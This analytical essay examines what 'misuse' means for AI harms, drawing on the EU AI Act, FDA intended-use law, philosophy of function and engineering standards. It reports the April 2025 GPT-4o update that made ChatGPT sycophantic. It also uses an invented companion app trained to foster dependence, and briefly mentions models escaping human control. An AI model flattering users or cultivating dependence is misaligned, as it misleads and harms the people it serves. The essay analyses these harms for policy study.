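# When Harm from an AI System's Intended Function Is Called Misuse

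## What is in dispute when a harm is called misuse

In writing about artificial intelligence, "misuse" is the usual word for harm that people blame on how someone used an AI system rather than on the system itself. It is easy to find cases where probably no one would object to the word. In 2023, users of the online forum 4chan used a voice-cloning model from the company ElevenLabs to make celebrities appear to say hateful and violent things. Microsoft and OpenAI have reported that state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China used the chatbot ChatGPT for phishing, or sending messages that trick people into handing over passwords or access. Both examples come from *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann's (2025) study of recorded incidents for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

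"Misuse" is harder to apply when the system did what its developer built, trained or sold it to do and somebody was harmed. Companies use the term in these cases too. OpenAI pleaded misuse when the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT, sued the company. Whether the term fits depends on what counts as the system's intended function (what the developer declared, what training rewarded, or what most people use it for) and on the test for misuse (intent to harm, breach of terms, departure from purpose, or unforeseeability).

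### Developers, deployers and users

Calling a harm misuse attributes it to one party in a chain of developer, deployer and user. The developer is the organisation that builds an AI model or system and offers it under its own name. The deployer runs the system in its own product or work. The user is the person who operates the system or talks to it. One organisation can hold two of these roles. For example, OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, and the people who type into it are its users. If OpenAI built a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company, as in Hoffmann's illustration, OpenAI would be the developer, the insurer the deployer, and the insurer's customers the users.

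The European Union's AI Act uses the word "provider" for the developer. Its definition of a deployer, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, excludes anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so somebody chatting with an app at home is a user, not a deployer. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) applied the Act's definitions to 9,001 recorded AI incidents. Under its coding rules, a lone person who makes a deepfake for revenge is a private user, while a person who runs a scam for money is, oddly, a deployer, like a bank or a hospital. The rules also cover misuse by deployers and outside attackers, not just by users.

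### Four kinds of text

People use the word "misuse" in at least four kinds of document, for different purposes.

A usage policy, or acceptable-use policy, is the developer's published list of what customers and users may do with its product. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that developers make these lists binding by writing them into terms of service or copyright licences, and reserve the right to limit a rule-breaker's queries or ban the account. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, people who break the rules may lose access or face other penalties, and they can appeal. Business customers accept the same rules because OpenAI's *Business Terms* incorporate them.

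A developer's usage policy determines who may be cut off, even if nobody has been harmed. For example, OpenAI forbids unsolicited safety testing, so a researcher who looks for faults in the system without permission breaks the rules even if the only result is a bug report. A person can also be harmed while following every rule.

A risk taxonomy sorts AI harms or risks into categories. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, gathered 1,725 risks from 74 earlier taxonomies and sorted them into seven domains, one of which is "malicious actors and misuse". They offer the repository to developers as a checklist for design reviews, to auditors as a structure for audits, and to regulators as a way to define vague words like "harm". The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the evidence written for governments, uses three broad categories, which the law blog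 Inside Privacy lists as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Researchers then count and study harms under these headings, and their counts can differ widely. Allmendinger and colleagues used the domains from *The AI Risk Repository* and put 43% of their incidents under malicious actors and misuse and 13% under failures and limitations of the AI system. Hoffmann used a different scheme on a random sample of 200 incidents and found that AI failures were the most common mechanism, with 89 cases. The results differ partly because Allmendinger and colleagues drew on three databases and Hoffmann on one. They also differ partly because Hoffmann counts biased output as an AI failure, while *The AI Risk Repository* has a separate domain for discrimination. Both studies also depend on what journalists chose to report, and Hoffmann suspects that human misuse gets more coverage than less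 noticeable harms from working systems.

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its strongest models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability, and OpenAI (2026) describes it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to Fortune (2025), the dangers it addresses include a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, a model that assists hackers, and a model that improves itself and escapes human control. The person making the weapon and the hackers are misusing the model in the ordinary sense.

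*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes how a developer tests for a danger it has classed as misuse. The developer measures the model on "proxy" tasks that it believes track the abilities a person would need from the model to cause severe harm. Poor performance is evidence that release is tolerably safe. If the model does well, the developer must show that its safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, will hold. The procedure covers only what a hostile person could get out of the model. A company may also test for other things, but this kind of framework doesn't commit it to doing so.

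The last kind of text is liability doctrine, the rules by which courts decide who pays for an injury. A company sued by a customer may argue that the customer misused the product, and if the court agrees, the customer may recover less or nothing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes to go further and shield developers from tort claims (civil suits for injury or loss), but only for harms that arise from user misuse. Developers would stay liable for harm from their own use of their models, and under statutes such as consumer protection law. The proposal also allows for a narrower shield covering only incidents below some threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. It is not law anywhere, but if a legislature adopted it, many lawsuits would depend on whether the user's conduct counted as misuse.

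### An invented companion app

In an invented example, a company develops and runs a companion app, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend. The company trained it to lengthen conversations, rewarding replies that kept people typing. The app's terms describe it as entertainment and forbid users to rely on it for emotional support. A man who has just moved to a new city starts talking to it for a few minutes in the evening. After some months, although nothing in the software has broken, he talks to it for five hours a day, has stopped answering his friends, and panics when the service goes down.

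Under the company's usage policy, he has misused the app, and the company may close his account. Slattery and colleagues' taxonomy would place his case under "overreliance and unsafe use", a heading that explicitly includes emotional dependence and belongs to a different domain from misuse. A safety framework like OpenAI's would probably not cover his case, since OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A court could find a design defect, meaning a danger in the product's design that is present in every copy, because the company trained the app to produce the behaviour that hurt him.

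So the same five hours a day can be misuse under the company's policy and a fault of the product in court. These findings don't contradict each other, because the company is asking whether the man broke a rule and the court is asking who should bear the loss. It is a mistake to treat the answer to one question as an answer to the other, as when a company cites a breach of its terms as if the breach explained why the man became dependent.

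Taxonomies also disagree about the man's case. The International AI Safety Report 2026 treats threats to human autonomy, including dependence on AI tools, as systemic risks, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Hoffmann doesn't count the effects of AI companions on human relationships, reasoning that such harms rarely appear as separate incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues also ask their coders to decide whether each harm arose within the system's purpose or from misuse. Coders must answer "within purpose" if people were using the system for what it is evidently for, even when its design caused the harm. The man's case seems to fit that rule. But coders must also determine the purpose from how the developer presents the system, and here the developer has written "entertainment" and ruled out emotional support. A coder who relied on those terms could therefore answer "misuse"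 and still be following the rules.

### The question, and three claims that are easy to run together

Nobody disputes that users sometimes misuse AI. The question is whether the label also covers harms that the product's normal operation produces.

"Normal operation" needs care as a term, because a system can work perfectly during a clear case of misuse. Antisemitic groups once attached the label "Jewish baby stroller" to pictures of portable ovens on wheels. Google's image search matches the words in a query to the words beside a picture, and because no such product existed, anyone who searched for the phrase got the ovens. Hoffmann calls this misuse, surely correctly, though the search algorithm did exactly what Google designed it to do. For the same reason, Allmendinger and colleagues tell their coders to look at the use that led to the harm, not at whether the system worked.

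The opposite case is a scheduling system that Starbucks introduced to match its staff to the expected number of customers. It gave workers constantly changing shifts, often at short notice, and weekly hours that varied widely. No hostile user was involved, and Hoffmann classifies the case as integration harm, which means unintended harm from a working system in a setting it does not suit. Unlike the image-search case, which needed a group of people working to corrupt the results, this one needed only the system and a manager who used it. The companion app is closer to the Starbucks case, since the man did what the training encouraged him to do. But he also did something the terms forbade, which gives the company a reason to say "misuse" that Starbucks never had.

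Someone who objects to the label may be making any of three claims. One is that the label is sometimes inaccurate because it describes a use as contrary to the product's purpose when the facts suggest otherwise. Checking this requires detailed knowledge of the system. In 48 of the 200 incidents that Hoffmann sampled, the public record did not show whether somebody had misused an ordinary model or had built one for the harmful purpose from the start. That figure shows how often an outsider cannot tell, but it does not prove that anybody applied the label wrongly. The unclear cases also involve somebody with a harmful aim, which the man with the companion app never had.

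Another claim is that people act differently because a harm is labelled misuse. Hoffmann separates misuse from harm by design, where the developer built the system to do something harmful, because the remedy then falls on a different party. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to the risk disclosures of companies registered with the US securities regulator. Misuse accounted for 43% of all incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, and the record named no developer or deployer in 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents. This could mean that companies are overlooked once a harm counts as misuse, but it is at least as plausible that the names are missing because scammers seldom announce which tool they used, which would be true under any label. Evidence for an effect has to show that a different label would have led to a different outcome.

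The remaining claim, that the effects are unfair, is a moral one, and counting incidents cannot establish it without some view of what developers owe their users. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, starts from system safety, the engineering discipline that manages hazards across a whole system, including its operators, its users and the organisations around them. Because this approach treats safety as a property of the whole system, Dobbe objects to calling harm "unintended" when it results from a malfunction that people could have foreseen. A defender of developers can reply, as Hoffmann also grants, that developers cannot anticipate every use of a general-purpose model and that safeguards inconvenience other users. For example, a filter strict enough to stop phishing emails will probably stop some ordinary emails too.

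Each of these claims can be true without the others. The man with the companion app broke the terms, so the label is accurate as a report of a breach. It may still be unfair to leave him with the loss if the company knew what its training would do to people like him. If a researcher misclassified his case in a taxonomy that no regulator or company consults, the label would be inaccurate but would not affect him.

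## What counts as an AI system's intended function

Whether the man using the companion app strayed from its purpose depends on how one defines that purpose. The definition could come from the company's terms, which call the app entertainment, from the app's training, or from what most customers do with it.

"Intended function" can therefore mean three different things. The declared purpose is what the developer says the system is for, in its instructions, marketing and terms. The trained objective is what the developer optimised the system to do. The evident use is what most people use it for. Often all three coincide. A company that sells a transcription tool will normally have trained it to transcribe speech, and its customers will use it for that. With the companion app, they differ. The company will cite its terms, and the man's lawyer will cite what the app was trained to do and, if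 most customers use it as he does, how they use it.

### Declared purpose in the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act bases a system's intended purpose on what its provider declares. Article 3 defines "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the particular context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions for use, sales and promotional material, statements and technical documentation. Training matters only if the provider describes it in those sources, and how people actually use the system is not part of the definition.

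Other definitions in the Act depend on this one. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is defined as use outside the intended purpose, so a provider who describes the purpose more narrowly makes more uses count as misuse. The Act also defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. By that measure, the companion app performs well if it entertains people, even if some of them can't stop using it.

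This approach makes sense because the AI Act is a product safety law, and a manufacturer has to know before the sale what to test for. If the purpose depended on what customers later did, it could change after the tests were over. One objection is that providers write the documents and gain from writing them narrowly. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers were already excluding "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, from their policies. High-risk uses trigger most of the Act's duties.

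The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, gives a partial answer. Under the draft, a provider can't escape the high-risk category just by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or general presentation of the product promote them. Any limit has to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. If regulators treated the companion app the same way, an advertisement for "a friend who is always awake" would count against a clause forbidding emotional reliance. But the draft is non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also considers only evidence that the provider itself produced, so a company could keep all its documents consistently narrow and still train its product to do something else.

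### Intended use in the US rule on medical devices

American law on medical devices also depends on what a product is intended for, but it allows more kinds of evidence. A product is a device if, for example, its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then has authority over it. eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the regulation at 21 CFR 801.4, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The intent is "objective" because the FDA infers it from what the firm says, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances in which the firm distributes it. One such circumstance is that people use the product, with the firm's knowledge, for a purpose that appears in neither its labelling nor its advertising.

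The words "design or composition" date from 2021, though Sidley's *Five ways FDA's new final rule on intended use* (2021) reports that the FDA described them as reflecting its existing policy. Under these words, an AI system's training could presumably count as evidence of its intended use. If a company fine-tuned a chatbot on transcripts of therapy sessions and sold it as a "wellness companion", the fine-tuning would be part of the design.

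One limit on the rule is that the FDA won't treat a firm as intending a new use for an authorised device solely because the firm knows that doctors use it that way. This protects manufacturers when doctors depart from the label, as they often do. It seems to give little protection to the developer of a general chatbot, because the FDA hasn't authorised the chatbot and most people who use it for their health aren't doctors.

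The FDA explained how the test applies to mental health software in *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for a committee meeting that November. The first step is to identify the intended use from the evidence 801.4 allows. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not a device. Some programs, such as one that gives psychiatric patients a "skill of the day" to use when they feel anxious, are devices but pose so little risk that the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements. Products intended to diagnose or treat a psychiatric condition, including chatbots that act as therapists, are devices the FDA means to oversee.

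In practice the label still seems to matter a great deal. The FDA acknowledged that companies sell most mental health apps as wellness products, which it has not reviewed. By then it had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health. The committee also discussed hypothetical products that a company would openly offer as treatment, which excludes chatbots whose developers disclaim any medical purpose. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the committee hesitated to recommend a prescription therapy chatbot for higher-risk patients without a clinician's oversight.

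*Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, from the research institute Data & Society, reports that language models regularly function as mental health tools however developers label them, and that many developers deliberately choose words like "wellness" and "companionship" to avoid regulation. Both findings are reasons to look at a system's evident use rather than its label. But evident use is hard to determine when a product has many uses. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as widely used for mental health support, though nobody designed them specifically for it. If one conversation in fifty were about a user's mental health, that would be a very large number of conversations, but most people would still be using the system mainly for other things. Evident use also doesn't show that a use is acceptable,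 since most users of a "nudify" app may want fake nude pictures of people who never agreed to them.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, launched in January 2026, is a good test of the American rule. The product lets people upload their health records and ask about test results, and OpenAI's website describes it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Quincy Martin, a student fellow, and Alex Peile, a law student at Harvard, argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that this disclaimer doesn't settle the product's intended use, because the FDA may also consider its design and what OpenAI knows about how people use it. They add that a lack of safeguards against self-diagnosis is part of the design. That last argument would cover too many products. A search engine doesn't stop people from looking up a cough either, and hardly anyone would conclude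 that its maker intends it as a diagnostic device. Martin and Peile mention better evidence, though they present it as a source of risk. OpenAI deliberately built ChatGPT Health to tailor its answers to the user's own records, which older medical websites didn't do.

On the other side, Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, argues that treating mental health chatbots as medical devices would burden simple tools that help people in need. That argument is about whether the FDA should regulate the chatbots, so it may be right even if they plainly meet the definition of a medical device.

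The FDA has not settled the question. Its August 2026 discussion paper lists uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use as one of the risks of generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. But the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper doesn't explain which generative AI functions are devices. The agency describes the paper as neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. American regulators can disregard a disclaimer, but chatbot developers don't yet know when they will.

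### What philosophers say about the function of artefacts

Philosophers have had much the same argument about ordinary tools. *Technical Functions* (Houkes and Vermaas, 2010) starts from the "use plan", a series of actions someone takes with an object to reach a goal. The plan for a kettle is to fill it, switch it on, wait and pour. Designers work out such plans and communicate them to users. An object's function is, roughly, the capacity that makes the plan work and for which the designers chose the object. People also need good reason to believe that the object has this capacity, so a company can't make therapy a chatbot's function just by announcing it.

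This theory is close to defining function by declared purpose, although a developer can communicate a plan through an interface or a suggested question as well as through its terms. Its weakness is the authority it gives designers. Users also invent plans, as Houkes and Vermaas accept, and pass them on to others. When thousands of people teach each other online how to use a chatbot as a therapist, their plan exists alongside the company's. Somebody then has to decide which plan sets the standard for proper use, and the chatbot's capacities can't determine the answer because both plans may work.

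Ruth Millikan's theory, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), relies on history instead. Simplifying a little, a thing has the "proper function" of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists because they did. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and their owners survived to have children. The theory explains malfunction, since a heart too damaged to pump still has that history and therefore that function. It also excludes side effects such as the thumping noise hearts make, which doesn't explain why hearts exist.

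Beth Preston applied this kind of theory to artefacts in *Why Is a Wing Like a Spoon?* (1998). She argued that an artefact's function depends on why people keep making it, and gave less weight than many philosophers to the inventor's intentions. Manufacturers first sold aspirin as a painkiller, but they now also make low-dose tablets because aspirin helps prevent blood clots. On Preston's view, aspirin has acquired a second proper function. An evident use of an AI system could become its function in the same way, if demand for that use is part of why the developer keeps the system running.

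Vermaas and Houkes object that such theories can't handle novelty. The first aeroplane had no ancestors that flew, but flying was surely its function. Millikan replies that a new object can derive a function from its maker's intentions, which makes function depend on the designer again in such cases. Preston accepts that a new object has no proper function yet, only a role it currently plays. This position is awkward for AI, because a model may be only a week old when it first harms someone.

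The British management theorist Stafford Beer said that "the purpose of a system is what it does". He thought observed behaviour was a better place to start than anyone's stated good intentions. If a company says for years that its app is for entertainment, and all that time the app makes people dependent, Beer would start with the dependence to work out the app's purpose.

Taken literally, however, Beer's saying makes every side effect a purpose. One purpose of a bus would be to produce exhaust fumes, and one purpose of a hospital would be to infect some of its patients. Nothing could malfunction either, because whatever a broken machine did would be its purpose. So the saying can't serve as a definition for separating misuse from normal operation. It works better as a rule of evidence. If managers know about an effect, could cheaply prevent it and let it continue for years, it is reasonable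 to suspect that they want it or at least don't mind it. But people can tolerate an effect without aiming at it, as a bus company does with exhaust fumes.

### Was ChatGPT's flattery a malfunction?

In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT publicly exposed a gap between the system's trained objective and its declared purpose. OpenAI had changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, to make its default personality feel "more intuitive and effective" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). The update, released on 25 April, made the model sycophantic, meaning it sought people's approval at the expense of good answers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May, reported that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI called these effects unintended and noted that they raised concerns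 about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI trains the model by scoring its replies with a reward signal and adjusting the model so that high-scoring kinds of reply become more likely. In this update, according to the post-mortem, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. The company believed that its changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", as quoted by Futurism.

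Some invented numbers show how this can happen without anything breaking. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If only the primary signal counts, the frank reply wins by 8 to 6. If user feedback makes up 40% of the total, the frank reply gets 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8, and the flattering one gets 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2. The order reverses as soon as feedback counts for more than a third. Neither signal has to be faulty, and nobody has to want flattery. (The real signals and weights are not public, and OpenAI suspected that changes to memory and fresher data had also played a part.)

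OpenAI had some warning from its "vibe checks", in which people at the company try out a model before launch to catch problems that automated tests miss (OpenAI, quoted in Willison, 2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off". But a small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test liked it, and OpenAI sided with them. It had no specific test for sycophancy that might have settled the disagreement.

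Judged by the declared purpose, the flattery looks like a malfunction, since OpenAI wanted a more effective assistant and got one that flattered users. One could also call it a malfunction based on the training. OpenAI had a signal that restrained sycophancy and never meant to weaken it, so the system arguably failed to do what it was designed to do.

Flattery was probably a function of the system as OpenAI had trained it, but not OpenAI's purpose. A thermostat set to the wrong temperature is not malfunctioning when it heats the room to that temperature. Similarly, the training process worked, and the mistake was in what OpenAI chose to reward. The model came to flatter because earlier flattering replies had scored well, so Millikan's definition fits surprisingly well if applied to the model's habits rather than to the whole product. Beer's saying would go further and make flattery the purpose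 of ChatGPT for those three days, which is hard to reconcile with how quickly OpenAI withdrew the update. The case for calling flattery the purpose would be much stronger if OpenAI had studied the effects and kept the update because people liked it.

None of these answers makes the episode a case of misuse, because people typed messages and pressed the buttons that OpenAI had given them.

### Models that are for almost anything

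GPT-4o also raises a problem that the transcription tool doesn't. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI system partly by its capability to serve a variety of purposes, and a company can sell such a system without naming any particular one. If the system's purpose is whatever it can do, almost no use departs from that purpose, including writing a phishing email. If its purpose is whatever the usage policy doesn't prohibit, the developer can change the purpose by editing the policy. In November 2025, Law360 reported that OpenAI had recently updated its policy to prohibit using its products for medical advice that requires a licence. Under this second definition, such an edit can put a question outside the system's purpose without changing the model's answer.

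Developers can answer the charge that a general system is for everything by arguing that failing to prevent a use is different from designing a system for it. Dessislava Savova, a lawyer, makes this argument in an interview for Bertuzzi's article, which CEE Legal Matters reprinted. The argument is surely right about phishing, but it is less convincing when the company sells its product as able to do anything.

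The European Commission's draft guidelines take the tougher line for high-risk uses. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit it, the Commission will treat its intended purpose as including high-risk uses, especially where these are feasible and foreseeable. The provider then has to accept the duties that come with those uses. That seems fair, but it gives the provider a strong reason to write exclusions into its usage policy, which would then define the purpose after all. The consistency requirement makes this harder because the provider must narrow its advertising as well as its terms, but the model remains just as capable of the excluded uses.

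When a published policy defines an AI system's purpose, people can at least find out in advance what they may do, and big customers have some say in the policy. Savova told Bertuzzi that the most advanced business customers already examine acceptable-use policies when they negotiate licences. But the man with the companion app did not negotiate anything. Even companies can take on legal duties without realising it, because under the AI Act an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. In Bertuzzi's example, Microsoft forbids the use of its assistant Copilot for filtering job applications, and one employee of a customer uses it to screen CVs anyway. Because Microsoft's policy forbids this use, the customer may now have the duties of a high-risk provider without its managers knowing, and could face a fine of up to 3% of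 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Bertuzzi also asks what would happen if OpenAI banned CV screening for everyone except a few valuable clients. One possible answer is that the clients and the public would have different systems because the intended purposes differ, even if the underlying model were the same. That sounds strange as a claim about software, but it makes more sense if a declared purpose belongs to the offer a company makes to particular customers, since one model can be part of many offers.

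It may be better to consider each use of a general-purpose model separately than to look for its single function. American medical device law already works somewhat like this. The FDA regulates particular "software functions", so a chatbot that writes poems could still be a device in so far as it diagnoses illnesses. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) similarly advises developers to list the uses that customers might attempt beyond the intended one, reassess the risk if any of these is more sensitive, and review the list at least once a year. This advice assumes that the developer has an intended use in mind, but the method works even if that use turns out to be a small part of what people do with the model.

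For each use, one can then ask whether the developer promoted it, trained the model for it, or knew it was common. The answers may well differ for phishing, CV screening and late-night conversation with a lonely user. Anyone can check what a company has promoted, but the company holds most of the evidence about training and actual use. Outsiders know about the thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o, for example, because OpenAI chose to publish it.

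## What counts as misuse

People who agree on what an AI system is for can still disagree about whether somebody misused it. The man with the companion app meant no harm, but he broke the company's terms, and the company could easily have predicted that he would. Whether he misused the app depends on which of four common tests one applies: whether he intended harm, whether he broke the developer's terms, whether he departed from the app's declared purpose, or whether his use was unforeseeable to the developer.

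### Intent to harm

The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, points out that many people take "misuse" to mean acting with bad intentions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) similarly counts a risk as misuse when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, and adds that the AI system "may function exactly as designed". Somebody who writes malware with a coding assistant is misusing it, however well the assistant works.

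Grey and Segerie also describe misaligned systems, which pursue goals nobody wanted, as working exactly as programmed. So on their account, knowing that a system worked as programmed doesn't tell us whether the user or the developer went wrong.

In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, misuse happens when a user "intentionally instructs the AI system to take actions that cause harm", with the extra condition that this goes against the developer's intent. A harmful instruction that the developer approves of is therefore not misuse under this definition.

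The extra condition matters for lethal autonomous weapons, which Grey and Segerie list among the misuse risks. If an army buys such a weapon and kills enemy soldiers with it, the army intends the harm but does nothing that the manufacturer objects to. This is misuse for Grey and Segerie but not for Google DeepMind. "Harm by design" seems a better name for it. Google DeepMind's scheme has no heading for harm that the developer wants, and the researchers acknowledge that their four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) are not exhaustive. They grouped risks by the safeguards that would help, and a company has little reason to build safeguards against customers who use its product as it hopes they will.

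Other researchers object that an intent test leaves out accidents. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, avoid "misuse" as a general heading because the word implies a deliberate act, and many failures come from oversights. Barrett and colleagues keep the word, but their "misuse case" includes both malicious and accidental misuse, whether by an attacker or an intended user. They group the two because one safeguard can often deal with both. For example, software that rejects badly formed input will stop some attackers as well as people who mistyped.

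*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses "misuse" in security for deliberate exploitation, such as tricking a language model into writing malicious code. In safety, it also uses the word for harm that a system's flaws cause during ordinary, non-hostile use. The paper's example is a person who relies on false medical advice that a model gave because of limitations in its training data. This seems to stretch the word too far, since the person asked a question and believed the answer. A term that covers both that person and a hacker can't help anyone decide which of them did something wrong.

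### Tests that don't depend on intent

Developers apply the breach-of-terms test whenever they enforce a usage policy, and they don't need to know anyone's motives to do so. CEE Legal Matters, for example, calls an employee's forbidden use of Copilot to screen CVs "misuse", without suggesting that the employee wanted to hurt any applicant.

As with a declared purpose, users can look up the rules, but the developer writes them. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to consider which potential uses would be unacceptable and to tell the people concerned, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. This advice is sensible, but a developer that follows it conscientiously could publish much the same list as one that forbids everything risky to protect itself in court.

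Article 3(13) of the EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the purpose the provider declared. The use must also be one that could result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from the system's interaction with other software, including other AI systems.

This definition doesn't require bad intent, harm, or a human misuser. Suppose one company's AI agent starts sending legal contracts to another company's translation tool and asking what they mean. If the tool is only for translation, this would be misuse under Article 3(13), although perhaps no person decided on it. Calling it misuse in this sense implies very little blame and doesn't excuse the provider. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse, so each use that falls under the definition gives them more work.

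Under the unforeseeability test, the user is solely responsible for a harm only if the developer could not reasonably have expected the use. According to the Johner Institute, the main risk and usability standards for medical devices don't require manufacturers to consider misuse that they couldn't reasonably foresee. The institute's example is a surgeon who uses a disposable scalpel meant for general surgery in experimental operations on tiny nerves. If a patient shares a single-use lancet with family members, against the instructions, that misuse is foreseeable.

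The institute warns manufacturers not to confuse what they failed to anticipate with what nobody could have anticipated, and suggests that they treat any act as foreseeable once it has happened. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, this rule would make almost every act foreseeable, because nearly everything will have happened at least once. The rule seems too strict for assigning blame, but it is more reasonable for deciding what a developer should write down and think about.

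### What engineers mean by error, abnormal use and misuse

Engineers who design medical devices and cars have more precise terms, and most of these terms come with instructions for the manufacturer.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes a standard for the user interfaces of medical devices, IEC 62366-1. IEC's *Medical devices* (2020) distinguishes normal use from abnormal use, and normal use includes mistakes. According to MedDeviceGuide, the standard defines a "use error" as something the user does or fails to do that leads to a different result than the manufacturer intended or the user expected. For example, a nurse might enter a laboratory value in the wrong unit. The manufacturer has to assess and reduce the risk of such errors, perhaps by displaying the unit in large letters beside the number. MedDeviceGuide concludes that use errors are failures of design,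 not of users. The definition doesn't imply this, since a nurse can be careless with a well-designed device, but the manufacturer still has to look for a remedy.

Abnormal use is a deliberate act, or a deliberate failure to act, that violates normal use and is "beyond any further reasonable means" of control through the interface. IEC's examples are sabotage, reckless use and deliberate disregard of safety information. The Johner Institute gives the example of a hospital technician who switches off the alarms on a ventilator because they keep going off. Manufacturers can use the IEC process to identify such risks, but it doesn't cover assessing or reducing them.

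The Johner Institute finds it puzzling that the definition mentions what the manufacturer can control. One good reason to include this is that a manufacturer could otherwise print a warning and call everyone who ignored it an abnormal user. Under the definition, the manufacturer must first do what it reasonably can with the interface. If the definition applied to the companion app, a clause against emotional reliance would not make the man's five hours a day abnormal use, at least if a reminder to take a break would have helped him.

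A second standard, ISO 14971 (*Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices*, 2019), covers all the risks of a medical device, not just those of its interface. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the manufacturer didn't intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Such misuse can be intentional or unintentional. The manufacturer has to document it, analyse its risks and control them where necessary.

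The same act can therefore have different names under the two standards. ISO (2020), in its guidance on applying ISO 14971, describes a device that is safe to use only once. The manufacturer's tests show that users understand the printed warnings against reuse, but that some will probably ignore them. Under IEC 62366-1 this can count as abnormal use, because no change to the interface would prevent it. Under ISO 14971 it is still foreseeable misuse, so the manufacturer has to analyse the risk and may need a safeguard outside the interface, such as a syringe plunger that locks after one injection.

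The example is relevant to AI because many developers' safeguards are also warnings. A developer may be able to show that people read and understood "this chatbot is not a therapist". Under ISO 14971, the developer would then have to ask how many of them will treat the chatbot as a therapist anyway, and whether to change the chatbot itself.

Carmakers have a standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers "functional insufficiencies", where a function's specification or performance isn't good enough for the situations it meets. Suppose a car brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian, and the camera works as specified but often misses people in heavy rain. This hazard falls under ISO 21448 rather than the ISO 26262 series, which covers faults, because no part is faulty.

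The table of contents of ISO's road-vehicle standard lists these remedies: modifying the system, restricting its functions, handing over authority, and addressing foreseeable misuse. In the camera example, the carmaker could add a radar, disable the feature in heavy rain, or return control to the driver with a warning.

Google DeepMind has a similar category for AI, which it calls "mistakes". Its example is an AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. DeepMind recommends ordinary engineering precautions, such as releasing a system in stages and checking its actions before they take effect.

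ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers. A late draft, listed by the Danish standards body DS as *Road vehicles*, distinguishes direct misuse, which can itself trigger dangerous behaviour by the car, from indirect misuse, which leaves the driver unable to control that behaviour when it occurs. Looking at a phone while the car steers is presumably indirect misuse. The standard excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. The draft's example is fixing a fake hand to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for real ones.

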